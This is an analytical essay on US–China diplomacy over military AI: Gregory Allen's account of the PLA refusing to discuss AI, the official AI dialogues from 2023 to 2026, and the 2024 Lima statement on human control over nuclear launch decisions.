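# Gregory C. Allen on US–China AI Talks and Keeping AI Out of Nuclear Command and Control

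## Allen's account of how China's military refused to discuss AI

Gregory C. Allen is a former Pentagon official who writes on AI, semiconductors and military technology. In September 2019 he joined the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), then the Pentagon's AI office. Stevens (2019) announced the move in *Gregory C. Allen to Serve as Chief of Strategy and Communications*, published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), where Allen had been an adjunct fellow. The announcement quoted a colleague praising his report "Understanding China's AI Strategy". Allen later became the JAIC's director of strategy and policy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS, 2022), a Washington think tank, said he frequently held diplomatic meetings in that job, including with China. CSIS hired him in April 2022, and he became founding director of its Wadhwani AI Center. He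 announced his departure in an April 2026 episode of CSIS's podcast, *The Next Chapter of the AI Policy Podcast*. SEMICON Taiwan's conference profile, *Mr. Gregory Allen*, lists him as founder and chief executive of Decision Tree Research, a firm that studies the geopolitics of strategic technologies.

Allen favors talks between the United States and China on military AI, but he distrusts China's public statements about wanting them. His distrust draws on his time at the Pentagon, when, he says, the US military twice asked China's military to discuss the risks of AI and was refused both times. This was before the two governments opened official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed human control of nuclear launch decisions that November.

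Much of Allen's argument depends on the fact that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), belong to the Communist Party and not to the government. Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and systems that detect an attack, inform leaders, and carry their orders to nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, by Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who was the JAIC's first director and Allen's boss, separates its functions from its machinery. The functions include consulting before a decision to use nuclear weapons and directing forces afterward, and the machinery is whatever the president uses to exercise authority over nuclear forces. An early-warning system uses sensors and software to detect and report an incoming attack. It doesn't launch weapons, but a false report can start a war if leaders believe it.

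### The commentary of May 2022

Allen made the refusals public in *One Key Challenge for Diplomacy on AI*, a short commentary CSIS published about a month after he arrived there. He began by explaining that machine learning performs better than older software at many tasks but also fails in new ways, which the Pentagon has very little practice in preventing, despite decades of preventing accidents with older software. He credited the department for its efforts, which included ethics principles, revised safety standards and funding for reliability research.

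Allen then argued that even if all this work succeeded completely, the United States would still face the danger of a failure in someone else's system. His example was a Chinese early-warning system that uses AI and wrongly reports an American surprise attack. China strikes, believing it is retaliating, and starts a war. American engineers can't fix a fault in Chinese software, so Washington can only try to persuade the PLA to look for the fault itself, which requires the two militaries to talk.

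Allen put the point more bluntly in an interview published in the ChinaTalk newsletter as *China + AI = Military Advantage* (Schneider and Zhang, 2023). He said the Pentagon normally likes its rivals' equipment to break, but not when a failure could lead to fighting nobody intended. He recalled the Cold War false alarms in which people thought they were under attack.

The example is hypothetical, and Allen offered no evidence that the PLA had put AI into its early-warning network. In testimony to a congressional commission, *Military Artificial Intelligence, the People's Liberation Army, and U.S.-China Strategic Competition* (2024), Jacob Stokes of CNAS expected China to hesitate before using AI for strategic decisions, partly because the technology was immature and partly because Chinese leaders insist on tight political control of nuclear weapons. But Allen's scenario does not require a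 machine with the authority to make decisions. A person could order the strike because of a false report, which would still meet the principle of human control.

Many people had asked for talks on this danger. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the American government, recommended that the Pentagon discuss AI and crisis stability with the Chinese military. Allen found similar appeals from China. Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the PLA, had argued in the *New York Times* in 2020 that the two countries would need more rules in AI and other fields. Fu Ying, a senior figure in China's legislature, had published calls for joint work on AI risk. In November 2021 the *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, ran a headline praising China's "global responsibility" for urging regulation of military AI at the United Nations.

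Allen wrote that while he was at the JAIC, the Pentagon twice asked to discuss AI with the Chinese military, which both times "refused to allow the topic on the agenda." The American government had never said this publicly. Allen added that the information was unclassified, as is nearly everything the United States tells China through formal channels.

Allen thought the PLA's refusal mattered, even though Chinese diplomats were willing to talk, because of how the Chinese state is organized. The foreign ministry belongs to the government, while the PLA belongs to the party. Xi leads both, but below him the ministry has no authority over the military, and Allen warned against treating it as a counterpart of the State Department. In the ChinaTalk interview, he observed that the PLA itself had said little about what limits on military AI it would accept. The Pentagon can therefore learn very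 little from a diplomat's assurance in Geneva about how Chinese officers test their software or what they do when it fails.

The two militaries do have a direct channel. The *Readout of December 2025 U.S.-China Defense Policy Coordination Talks* (2025), from the Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), records two days of meetings in Washington with Major General Ye Jiang. Ye came from the international office of the Central Military Commission, the party organ that commands the PLA, and was the sort of official Allen wanted the US to talk to.

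Allen also compared the refusals with China's position papers for the United Nations discussions on lethal autonomous weapons, which the Pentagon defines as weapons that select and attack targets without further human intervention. In its 2016 and 2018 papers, China supported a ban on using these weapons but not on developing them. Allen told ChinaTalk that news headlines around the world reported China's support for a ban but omitted that it didn't cover development. Meanwhile, he said, Chinese companies, some owned by the state or military, were advertising and exporting weapons with autonomous lethal capabilities, such as the Ziyan Blowfish A2.

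This comparison is less convincing than the account of the refusals. China's promise in those papers does not cover development, so a firm that builds an autonomous weapon does not break it. The exports are harder to excuse because customers buy weapons to use them, but an advertisement is poor evidence of what a weapon can do. Stokes called China's policy ambiguous and, in early 2024, saw no sign that any PLA weapon had meaningful autonomy from AI. The papers therefore show China winning praise for a position with a large loophole, which is less serious than breaking a promise.

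### What China gains by calling for talks

Near the end of the commentary, Allen found little reason for China to engage. The United States already publishes its rules and its methods for reducing risk, so the PLA can read them without giving anything in return. China also improves its reputation by calling for dialogue. As evidence, Allen pointed to the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge, who had cited China's public diplomacy in a book as an encouraging sign. Real talks would require the PLA to disclose something and would add little to the reputation China already has.

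If that is right, the obvious remedy is to make refusal damaging to China, and the commentary tried to do that. Allen conceded that the American government and Chinese scholars might never persuade the PLA, but he wanted the rest of the world at least to know which side had declined. Stokes and Daniel Remler later argued similarly in CNAS's *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026) that if China walks out of talks or uses them for show, Washington will look like the more responsible side.

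The other remedy, for Washington to stop giving its information away, would be difficult. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official whom Allen interviewed for CSIS's *The State of DOD AI and Autonomy Policy* (2024), said the department had rewritten its directive on autonomous weapons because outsiders suspected it of "building killer robots in the basement" and some of its own staff thought the old directive banned such weapons altogether. The Pentagon publishes these rules largely for American readers and allies, and could not withhold them to bargain with China without confusing its own people again.

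Allen's account of incentives also omits China's own interest in preventing a false alarm in Beijing, which would be a catastrophe for China as well. In the ChinaTalk interview, Allen himself spoke of a "shared incentive" to prevent one. The PLA therefore has a reason to talk, so when it refused, it must have either expected talks to do little about the danger or thought the drawbacks of taking part were too great.

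Later events only partly support the reputational part of Allen's argument. The Express Tribune's *China warns against US AI military use* (2026) reports that in March 2026 a spokesman for China's defense ministry warned that unrestricted American use of military AI could produce a "Terminator"-like future. This fits Allen's view that China gains by criticizing from outside. But Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* describes an international summit where neither country would sign the declaration, though China still promised "policy transparency." The contrast between an open America and a silent China is therefore weaker than it was in 2022.

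### How far the refusals rest on Allen's word

Allen was in a position to know because his job covered both policy and diplomacy with China. His account was also specific, and his former employer could have denied it. He repeated it in the ChinaTalk interview, saying that the Chinese "always refused that overture."

Both versions come from Allen alone, and he gave no dates and named nobody on either side. He did not say which meeting the agenda was for or what reason, if any, the Chinese officers gave. His time at the JAIC places the requests between September 2019 and April 2022, a period that includes the end of Donald Trump's first term and the start of Biden's.

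No other American official appears to have confirmed the story in public. Horowitz had a chance to do so in January 2024, when Allen asked him whether talks with China on military AI risk were desirable and likely. Horowitz replied that the Pentagon welcomed more exchanges with the Chinese military and pointed to the agreement Biden and Xi had reached two months earlier to resume them. He did not mention any earlier request, and Allen did not press him. Horowitz had only joined the Pentagon in April 2022, so he may have had no first-hand knowledge. A few weeks later, Stokes reviewed American diplomacy on military AI for the commission and also left out the requests.

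The indirect evidence supports Allen's account more. In May 2023 China turned down a meeting between the two countries' defense ministers. SpaceWar reported that a senior American defense official called this the latest in "a litany of excuses" going back to 2021. It also reported that China's foreign ministry, when asked about the meeting, would not confirm the refusal and said the United States knew the reasons for the difficulties. A military that was declining many kinds of contact could easily have declined to discuss AI.

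Yet the same pattern makes the refusals less informative. If the PLA was turning down most invitations, its refusal to discuss AI reflects its relations with Washington more than its views on AI. But Allen's reference to an agenda suggests that the two sides were arranging to meet and the PLA rejected this one item. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without the dates. The PLA probably did refuse, but its motive is much less certain, and Allen inferred it from incentives rather than from anything a Chinese officer had told him.

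### Why the PLA might have refused

Chinese scholars tend to cite distrust first. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University took part in the unofficial dialogue on AI and security that her center has run with the Brookings Institution since October 2019. In a Brookings panel discussion, *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), she blamed declining trust and fierce technological competition for the slow progress on confidence-building measures, and said that each new round of sanctions made even the scholars' meetings harder. She also acknowledged that "the government may not be ready" to discuss the subject directly. Her essay *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* lists American measures that China resents, including export controls and the blacklisting of Chinese firms.

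A second set of reasons concerns weakness. Stokes reported a fear among Chinese experts that American AI could sift sensor data well enough to find China's mobile missiles, which would undermine its nuclear deterrent. An army that depends on concealment has good reason to be wary of discussing how its warning systems fail. More broadly, according to a China-US Focus article, neither country is willing to appear weak in military AI. Chinese scholars of nuclear strategy also suspect that Washington uses talk of stability to preserve its lead. In *CICIR's Liu Chong on US-China Nuclear Talks*, Yuan introduces one such scholar, who thinks the American side equates stability with the present balance of power. His subject was nuclear arms, but an officer who held that view would be unlikely to welcome an American proposal on AI.

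The PLA does have failures it could discuss. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) worried that critics would dismiss Beijing's official statements as "cheap talk", so they turned to what Chinese officers and defense engineers write. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* draws on 59 Chinese-language journal articles from 2020 to 2022 about the obstacles to developing and fielding military AI. These articles qualify Allen's complaint that the United States knows "very little" about how carefully the PLA handles the technology, because they let outsiders read a good deal of what worries Chinese officers. But they are a poor substitute for asking the PLA what it actually does to test a system before it enters service.

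Lu Chuanying, another Chinese member of the Brookings panel, said governments had spent years on rules for responsible behavior in cybersecurity, but nobody could verify compliance, and they ended up accusing each other of breaking the rules. He thought AI governance had made a better start by focusing on safety, a more technical subject on which common ground is easier to find, and that cybersecurity should learn from it. A more suspicious colleague could see the record in cybersecurity as a reason to avoid talks on AI.

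Bresnick (2024), in *Could AI Lead to the Escalation of Conflict*, found Chinese defense experts worried that AI would make military crises harder for Beijing to control and benefit from. Yet he also saw Beijing becoming less willing to manage risk responsibly. Together, the findings suggest that the PLA's analysts can recognize the danger Allen described even if their superiors do not want to negotiate about it.

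The unofficial talks support that reading. They started within weeks of Allen's arrival at the JAIC, so Chinese experts were discussing AI accidents with Americans while, by his account, the PLA would not. Jacquelyn Schneider, who designed scenarios for the Brookings dialogue, said that even the early scenarios dealt with AI and nuclear use. In DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024), a former senior American official recalled an exercise in which one side's weapon kills the other side's pilot because of a faulty algorithm. The participants quickly saw that nobody would believe it was an accident unless the two militaries had already done a lot of work on safety. The official called this an eye-opener for the Chinese participants, who had come to discuss general principles.

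Allen wants these unofficial meetings to continue, but he told ChinaTalk that nobody should treat a remark made there as the position of the Chinese government or military. Some participants who come as academics are serving PLA officers, which makes their views more interesting but not official. He thought the Chinese participants generally sounded more like the foreign ministry than like China's weapons makers.

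If distrust and sanctions were the obstacle, as the Chinese scholars argue, the PLA should become more willing to discuss AI as relations improve. If China gains more from calling for talks than from holding them, as Allen argues, better relations alone should change little. Relations between the two militaries have warmed: in July 2026 a Pentagon official said that communication between them was "stronger than it has been in years," according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Two months earlier, Stokes and Remler were still urging the two presidents to add military AI to the agenda of the revived military talks. This slightly supports Allen's explanation, though it is not public whether the Pentagon has asked the PLA a third time.

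## The official AI talks, from the 2023 agreement to the 2026 restart

According to Allen, China's military had twice refused to discuss AI by the time he left the Pentagon in 2022. In November 2023, Xi Jinping met Biden at Woodside, near San Francisco, and agreed that the two governments should discuss it. The White House later described their agreement on AI in a single clause, saying that both leaders "affirmed the need to convene" government experts on the risks of advanced AI systems. This committed them to a meeting, but they did not say which experts would come, how often they would meet, or whether "advanced AI systems" meant weapons, chatbots or both.

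Press coverage had led readers to expect much more. A few days before the summit, the South China Morning Post, citing unnamed sources, reported that the presidents were about to pledge a ban on AI in drones and in the command of nuclear weapons. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) traced the high hopes for a joint statement to that report. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a think tank, told Breaking Defense that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI's role in nuclear command and control.

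No pledge came, but the press continued to describe the talks as covering military AI. Asia Times said the coming talks would deal with AI in "sensitive military functions." A month later, the South China Morning Post's *China, US see risks AI systems can bring* reported that the presidents had agreed to work together on regulating military AI, though with "no specifics." The White House's later wording does not mention military uses.

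Biden and Xi also agreed at Woodside to resume contacts between their armed forces, but civilians ended up handling the AI talks. Two months later, Allen was still asking Horowitz whether talks on military AI were likely, which suggests he did not think Woodside had settled the matter.

### Geneva, May 2024

The first formal talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024, six months after the 2023 agreement. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and Foreign Minister Wang Yi had agreed in Beijing that April to hold them. Both governments kept expectations low. The White House said beforehand that the two sides would exchange views on the risks of advanced AI and what each was doing about them. *China and U.S. envoys to hold 1st top-level dialogue on artificial intelligence* (Keaten, 2024) mentioned shared standards as another possible subject. But American officials stressed that U.S. policies were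 not open to negotiation, according to the Reuters report *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks* (Martina and Hunnicutt, 2024).

That condition mattered because China had come to complain about Washington's policies. Keaten and Chan (2024) report in *In first AI dialogue, US cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that the American envoys raised "the misuse of AI" by China and others, and the Chinese envoys protested against American "restrictions and pressure." The White House did not say what misuse it meant. Two years later, the newsletter Geopolitechs guessed in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* that it involved surveillance, disinformation and human rights, and said the Chinese protest covered export controls on AI chips. Neither complaint concerned accidents, on which Allen thought the two countries had a shared incentive.

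The meeting ended without a joint statement, and China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) reported no concrete decisions. Each government published its own account and called the talks constructive. China wanted the United Nations at the center of AI rulemaking, while the United States spoke more loosely of building global consensus. *Parsing the Inaugural China-US AI Talks* (2024), from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, still called the precedent important and proposed human control over nuclear weapons as a subject for later rounds.

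According to the White House, Tarun Chhabra, a technology official on the National Security Council, and Seth Center of the State Department led an American team from the White House, State and Commerce. The Chinese team included officials from the foreign ministry, the science and industry ministries, the economic planning commission, the internet regulator and the office of the Communist Party's Central Foreign Affairs Commission. The White House named no defense ministry on either side. It introduced the Chinese list with the word "including," so the list may be incomplete, but it probably would have mentioned a PLA officer if one had attended.

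Allen had asked for talks in which the PLA itself would answer for its software. The Geneva talks did not provide that, though he is not known to have made the comparison. The PLA's absence should not be counted as a third refusal, because the Pentagon was also absent and no one has reported that Washington asked for Chinese officers to attend. Allen's warning about the foreign ministry only partly fits this delegation, because one of the bodies present belongs to the party, not the government. But that body handles foreign policy, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, was not listed.

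Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the Geneva meeting "focused on AI military applications," but the White House mentioned safety, risk management, economic development and misuse, and nothing specifically military. If Brookings is right, the two governments focused on military AI with no named defense official in the room, which is close to what Allen had warned against.

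Brookings also called the meeting a mismatch, with American technical experts facing Chinese political and foreign policy officials. That description is a little unfair, because the Chinese delegation included the science ministry, but according to Geopolitechs, the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania took the lead and the more technical agencies played a supporting role. Geopolitechs inferred that Beijing saw the dialogue mainly as a way to steady relations with Washington, much as it had once used climate talks. An official with that job can keep a dialogue going but is unlikely to know how the PLA tests a warning system, or to be allowed to discuss it.

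Allen discussed the official talks on CSIS's *The AI Policy Podcast* on February 8, 2024, three months before the Geneva meeting, and again on May 20 and June 3, shortly after it. His opinion of the meeting is uncertain, because press coverage does not seem to have quoted him and the episode titles and descriptions give only his subjects. His 2022 argument suggests he would have been unenthusiastic, since China got credit for attending, complained about chips and, as far as either government's account shows, disclosed nothing about its armed forces. On the other hand, China did attend, though it had little reason to if calling for talks already gave it most of the benefit, as Allen argued.

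### Two years of silence, then a restart

In August 2024 Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met Wang Yi in Beijing. According to the Chinese account, reproduced in English in Pekingnology's *Readouts of Wang Yi*, they agreed to hold a second round of the AI dialogue "at an appropriate time." According to the same sentence, they also agreed to a video call between regional military commanders, so the two governments were again keeping AI and military contacts separate.

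The two governments held no second round of official AI talks under Biden, so the two presidents made their November 2024 statement on nuclear weapons without one. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, wrote this September that the last official AI dialogue was in May 2024. After Trump returned to office, his administration was lukewarm about AI safety talks, according to Geopolitechs, and the two governments argued mostly about chips and computing power.

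Concern rose in both capitals in April 2026, when the American company Anthropic released Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyberattack abilities. Trump visited Beijing the next month. On May 19, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch a dialogue on AI between the two governments. The White House had not announced such an agreement. Asked on Fox News whether there might be guardrails, Trump said "That could be," but added that they were hard to set up between competitors. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was firmer, telling CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices so that "non-state actors don't get ahold of these models."

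Bessent's aim is much easier to achieve than Allen's. Neither government wants criminals or terrorists to have a powerful model, and both can say so without revealing anything about their own forces. But a useful answer about faults in a military system always reveals some information about that system.

Chow (2026) noted in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that the governments had announced few details by July. The talks took place in September, led by Bessent. According to Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, they were to be the first of Trump's second term devoted to AI alone, but China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed them within consultations on economic and trade issues. In Manhattan on September 20, Bessent proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents.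 *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the proposal did not cover chip export controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.

It accepted within the week, at least in principle. At the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, the White House published a list of results, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's State Council published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the two side by side, and they nearly match. Both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American list puts the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese list "in November 2026." The White House also said both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence," Trump's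 preferred name, but the State Council still called it AI.

Both governments have now confirmed the dialogue and the channel, going further than they did in May, but neither has published any terms. As the summit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents had reached no formal AI agreement, and the fact sheet that followed does not really contradict them. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, quickly set a limit, saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

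### An incident channel without a definition of an incident

The American proposal covered AI incidents that amount to national security threats. The White House did not say what would qualify, and Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it equally unclear what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, on November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. In a speech a week before that report, Bessent still spoke of an agreement to establish the channel, so it is a plan that nobody has yet shown to work.

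Allen's example of a false alarm in China's early-warning system shows a problem with some commentators' comparison of the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. The officers reading the alarm would think missiles were coming, not that an AI system had failed. They would need a fast, believable denial from the American military, which a line for reporting problems with AI models would not obviously provide. The channel could be more useful outside a crisis, if Chinese engineers found the fault and their superiors chose to mention it. It could also help after an accident, when one side has to explain that a weapon fired by mistake. Its usefulness depends on who answers. The only official publicly identified with the American end is the treasury secretary, and neither government has said that its armed forces will take part.

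It is not clear whether the exchange due by November took place. Bessent said on November 10 that the presidents' next meeting, in Shenzhen, would advance the dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there on November 19. They were far apart in public, judging by the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on keeping humans involved in military decisions. The Reuters report of that interview, published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), does not mention a session of the dialogue.

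The governments may count the presidents' conversation as the exchange, or officials may have met without announcing it. The meeting may also have been delayed, as the second round was in 2024. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

Allen does not appear to have commented on any of this since he announced his departure from CSIS, a month before the Beijing summit.

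### Talking without signing

Some American skeptics had recommended roughly this outcome, a dialogue and an alert line with no limits on anyone's AI. Before one of the Trump–Xi summits, the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets, advised the United States in *AI Dialogue with China* to talk but not to sign anything. Its argument rests on two treaties. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the tonnage of battleships, and the other signatories had spent years designing their navies around the caps when Japan withdrew in 1934 and built as it liked. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and then secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programs in history. R Street expects AI to be at least as hard to police. AI has no equivalent of tonnage to measure, and a laboratory that obeys a treaty looks the same from outside as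 one that cheats.

The Soviet case supports this better than the Japanese one. Japan left openly, and no inspector could have prevented that. The main worry with AI is secret cheating, which gives R Street a strong argument against any treaty that limits what laboratories may build. The argument is much weaker against the talks Allen wanted. If PLA officers lied in those talks about how they test their software, the United States would not have given up any weapons, but an American commander who believed them might be slow to suspect a malfunction.

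R Street's title also goes further than its argument. R Street praises the Cold War hotline, which Washington and Moscow set up through a signed memorandum in 1963. It objects to enforceable limits but would welcome crisis channels and even a gradual consensus on "AI-enabled military systems." On military systems, it is closer to Allen than to Bessent, whose department, it says, has "no business establishing technical norms around AI safety."

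Others value the talks for what Washington can learn from them. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, told an audience in July that dialogue is how the United States gets "visibility into where China is going." Chow also quotes her asking whether Americans want to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it." This argument may persuade people in Washington, but it would confirm the suspicions of a PLA officer who is asked how his systems fail. If each delegation comes to learn the other's weaknesses, sensible delegations will avoid revealing their own, and the two accounts of Geneva read as if both sides did so.

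Kelly and colleagues at the Institute for Security and Technology, a nonprofit, want Washington and Beijing to get used to talking before the first AI crisis. This proposal requires less of the two governments, since neither would have to share secrets or agree to give up an advantage. The exercise about a faulty weapon in the unofficial talks offers some support for it. But a habit of contact needs regular meetings, and the official dialogue went 28 months between its first and second sessions. The habit also has to form between the people who would be on duty in a crisis. Familiarity between treasury officials and trade negotiators will not do much to help a PLA commander decide whether to believe an American explanation.

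In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University doubted that the two countries would do anything ambitious while both prize AI as a means of competing, though she granted that each has an interest in avoiding a catastrophe. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* accepts that rivalry and distrust are fundamental, but adds that there must be agencies able to evaluate models, define what counts as an incident, and authorize the next step. Without them, an endorsement by two presidents "produces a channel rather than a process." Events since Woodside bear this out rather well. For the danger Allen described, the agencies would have to include the Pentagon and the Central Military Commission, and neither government has yet named its own as a participant.

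## The 2024 statement on human control over nuclear weapons

The most specific promise the United States and China have made about AI and war concerns nuclear weapons, and they made it outside their official AI talks. It began as American policy in 2022, when the Pentagon's review of nuclear policy committed the United States to keeping a human "in the loop" for every action critical to informing or carrying out a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. A speaker in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* said the United States was the first of the five formal nuclear weapons states to make this commitment, and that Britain and France adopted their own versions later that year.

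In February 2023 the State Department unveiled a declaration on the responsible military use of AI for other countries to endorse. It promised human involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on nuclear use. The word "informing" makes the commitment broad, because a president deciding whether to launch relies on sensors, analysts and briefings. By November the United States had removed the passage. Bonnie Jenkins, the department's ambassador for arms control, said that many countries had welcomed it but that the subject needed much more discussion, and that it was removed so that it would not become "a stumbling block," Breaking Defense reported. China had not signed the declaration. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told the same outlet that Beijing often refuses to endorse "responsible" practices because it considers the word politically charged.

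Meanwhile, the US spent a couple of years asking China to make a similar promise, according to the ChinaTalk speaker. In June 2024, a month after the Geneva talks, Deputy Secretary of State Kurt Campbell said China was avoiding any discussion that might suggest it would limit the growth of its nuclear arsenal. But he thought AI could be an exception, The Washington Times (2024) reported, because both countries understood "on some level" the challenge it presents to nuclear command and control. If Campbell was right, China may have had no objection to the principle but not wanted to start a discussion about its missiles.

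Chinese experts already knew the idea from the nuclear scenarios in the unofficial dialogue. At a Brookings event on the subject two months after the presidents' statement, a speaker said that "putting humans into that picture is critical for collaboration" (Brookings, 2025). No public evidence shows that the scholars supplied the wording or changed anyone's mind in Beijing.

In September 2024, China declined to support a document from a summit on military AI in Seoul that included the broad American formula. Two months later it accepted a sentence about nuclear weapons. When a reporter asked how China's position had changed, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, replied that the two countries had not had this agreement at Woodside and now they did. He left the reporter "to fill in the gaps," according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024).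 One possible explanation is that the request had become narrower, since the later sentence covers only the nuclear decision, while the Seoul text also covered everything critical to informing and executing it.

### What Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima

The presidents met in Lima on November 16, 2024, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons," according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). That sentence does not mention AI, but the sentences before and after it do, which connects it to the subject. The one after it calls for developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner." Zhao had described the word "responsible" as a problem for Beijing, but Beijing accepted it this time, at least in the American account.

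An official Chinese summary echoed the nuclear point, according to a wire report in Dawn. Sullivan called the statement an agreement. The ChinaTalk speaker said, "I wouldn't call it an agreement," but recalled the same sentence appearing in both readouts and counted that as a win by the standards of US–China arms control.

The American and Chinese readouts differ more in emphasis than on the nuclear statement. According to the Lowy Institute's *Reading between the lines*, the American readout largely repeats the one from Woodside a year earlier, with the nuclear sentence as its one notable development. The Chinese readout attributed remarks to Xi unusually directly, and the Mandarin version even used "I" for his thoughts on future relations. Xi also listed Taiwan among four "red lines" at the meeting. Donald Trump had just won the American election, and Beijing apparently cared more about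 setting out its terms for the next four years than about AI and nuclear weapons.

Allen does not appear to have said anything substantial in public about the Lima statement. Neither he nor Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, mentioned it when they reviewed the administration's AI diplomacy three weeks later in CSIS's *International AI Policy* (2024). They discussed the declaration on responsible military use of AI, which 56 countries had signed by then, but not the nuclear passage that Washington had cut from it. Allen thought the number of signatories remarkable because United Nations talks on autonomous weapons had failed to agree on a definition in ten years. China's nuclear weapons came up only as a reason for export controls, when Allen said Chinese procurement records showed American AI chips going into nuclear weapons development and delivery systems.

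### A human decision on a false report

A nuclear decision comes late in a series of steps carried out by people and machines. The table compares the 2022 American commitment with the Lima statement, based on a literal reading of both.

| Stage | What happens | US commitment, 2022 | Lima statement, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Satellites and radars pick up signs of a missile launch | Covers critical actions | Does not cover |
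| Assessment | Officers judge whether the signs mean an attack, and how large | Covers critical actions | Does not cover |
| Advice to leaders | Commanders brief the leader and present possible responses | Covers critical actions | Does not cover |
| Decision | The leader orders the use of nuclear weapons, or declines | Covers | Covers |
| Transmission of orders | Orders go out to missile crews, submarines and bombers | Covers critical actions | Does not cover |

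The sentence in the Lima statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, though some readers take it to cover more. Shanahan cites it as evidence of a growing consensus on a broader, sensible principle, that AI must never replace human judgment in the "authorization or execution" of a launch, which would include the last row.

Allen's example of an AI error in a Chinese early-warning system can be traced through these stages. The details here are inferred from his argument, not his own, and do not imply that China has built such a system. Suppose a Chinese satellite records bright flashes of sunlight on high clouds over the American Midwest, and the software that sorts its images classifies them as missile exhaust. The software's designers had no recordings of a real mass attack to train it on, so they used simulations, which contained nothing like these flashes.

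The report then goes to assessment, where a second program compares it with other data. If that program uses the first one's output, its result will tend to match, and the officers on duty will see what looks like independent confirmation. They tell their commanders that the attack is real. The commanders tell Xi that missiles will land in less than half an hour and that many of China's own missiles may not survive. A planning program has already ranked his options on the assumption that the attack is happening. Xi orders a strike, and the communications network transmits the order without error.

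In this scenario, a person with full authority made the decision, and no machine overruled him. China would have started a nuclear war by mistake without breaking the commitment it made in Lima.

People have stopped errors like this at an earlier stage. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported a handful of incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more. Petrov's job was to assess warnings, not to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so nothing in the Lima statement would stop either country from giving that job to software.

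The danger also depends on how long a leader can wait. China traditionally planned to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate afterward, so its leaders would know from the explosions whether a warning was true. The Pentagon says China is working toward an "early warning counterstrike," which means launching after a warning but before the first enemy warhead detonates. According to the Arms Control Association, a Chinese government document mentions improvements to early warning and rapid response but does not confirm that goal. A leader who can launch that early can act on a warning before it is confirmed, so the quality of the software behind the warning matters far more.

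AI does not always make false alarms more likely. Good software might notice that the flashes matched the angle of the sun, which a tired officer could miss. It would help leaders to know how a report was produced and how often that method has been wrong, but the Lima statement includes no commitment to find this out.

### Keeping AI out of the whole system

Neither government has promised to keep AI out of nuclear command and control altogether, which would mean excluding it from every row of the table. RSIS's *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability* distinguishes the Lima statement from the wider system and points out that both governments have been exploring how to use AI there. Two days after the Lima meeting, General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, described at CSIS how AI could make nuclear work more efficient. His plans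 did not contradict the statement his president had just endorsed. The host of CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* mentioned the two events together when introducing a debate about using AI in nuclear command and control.

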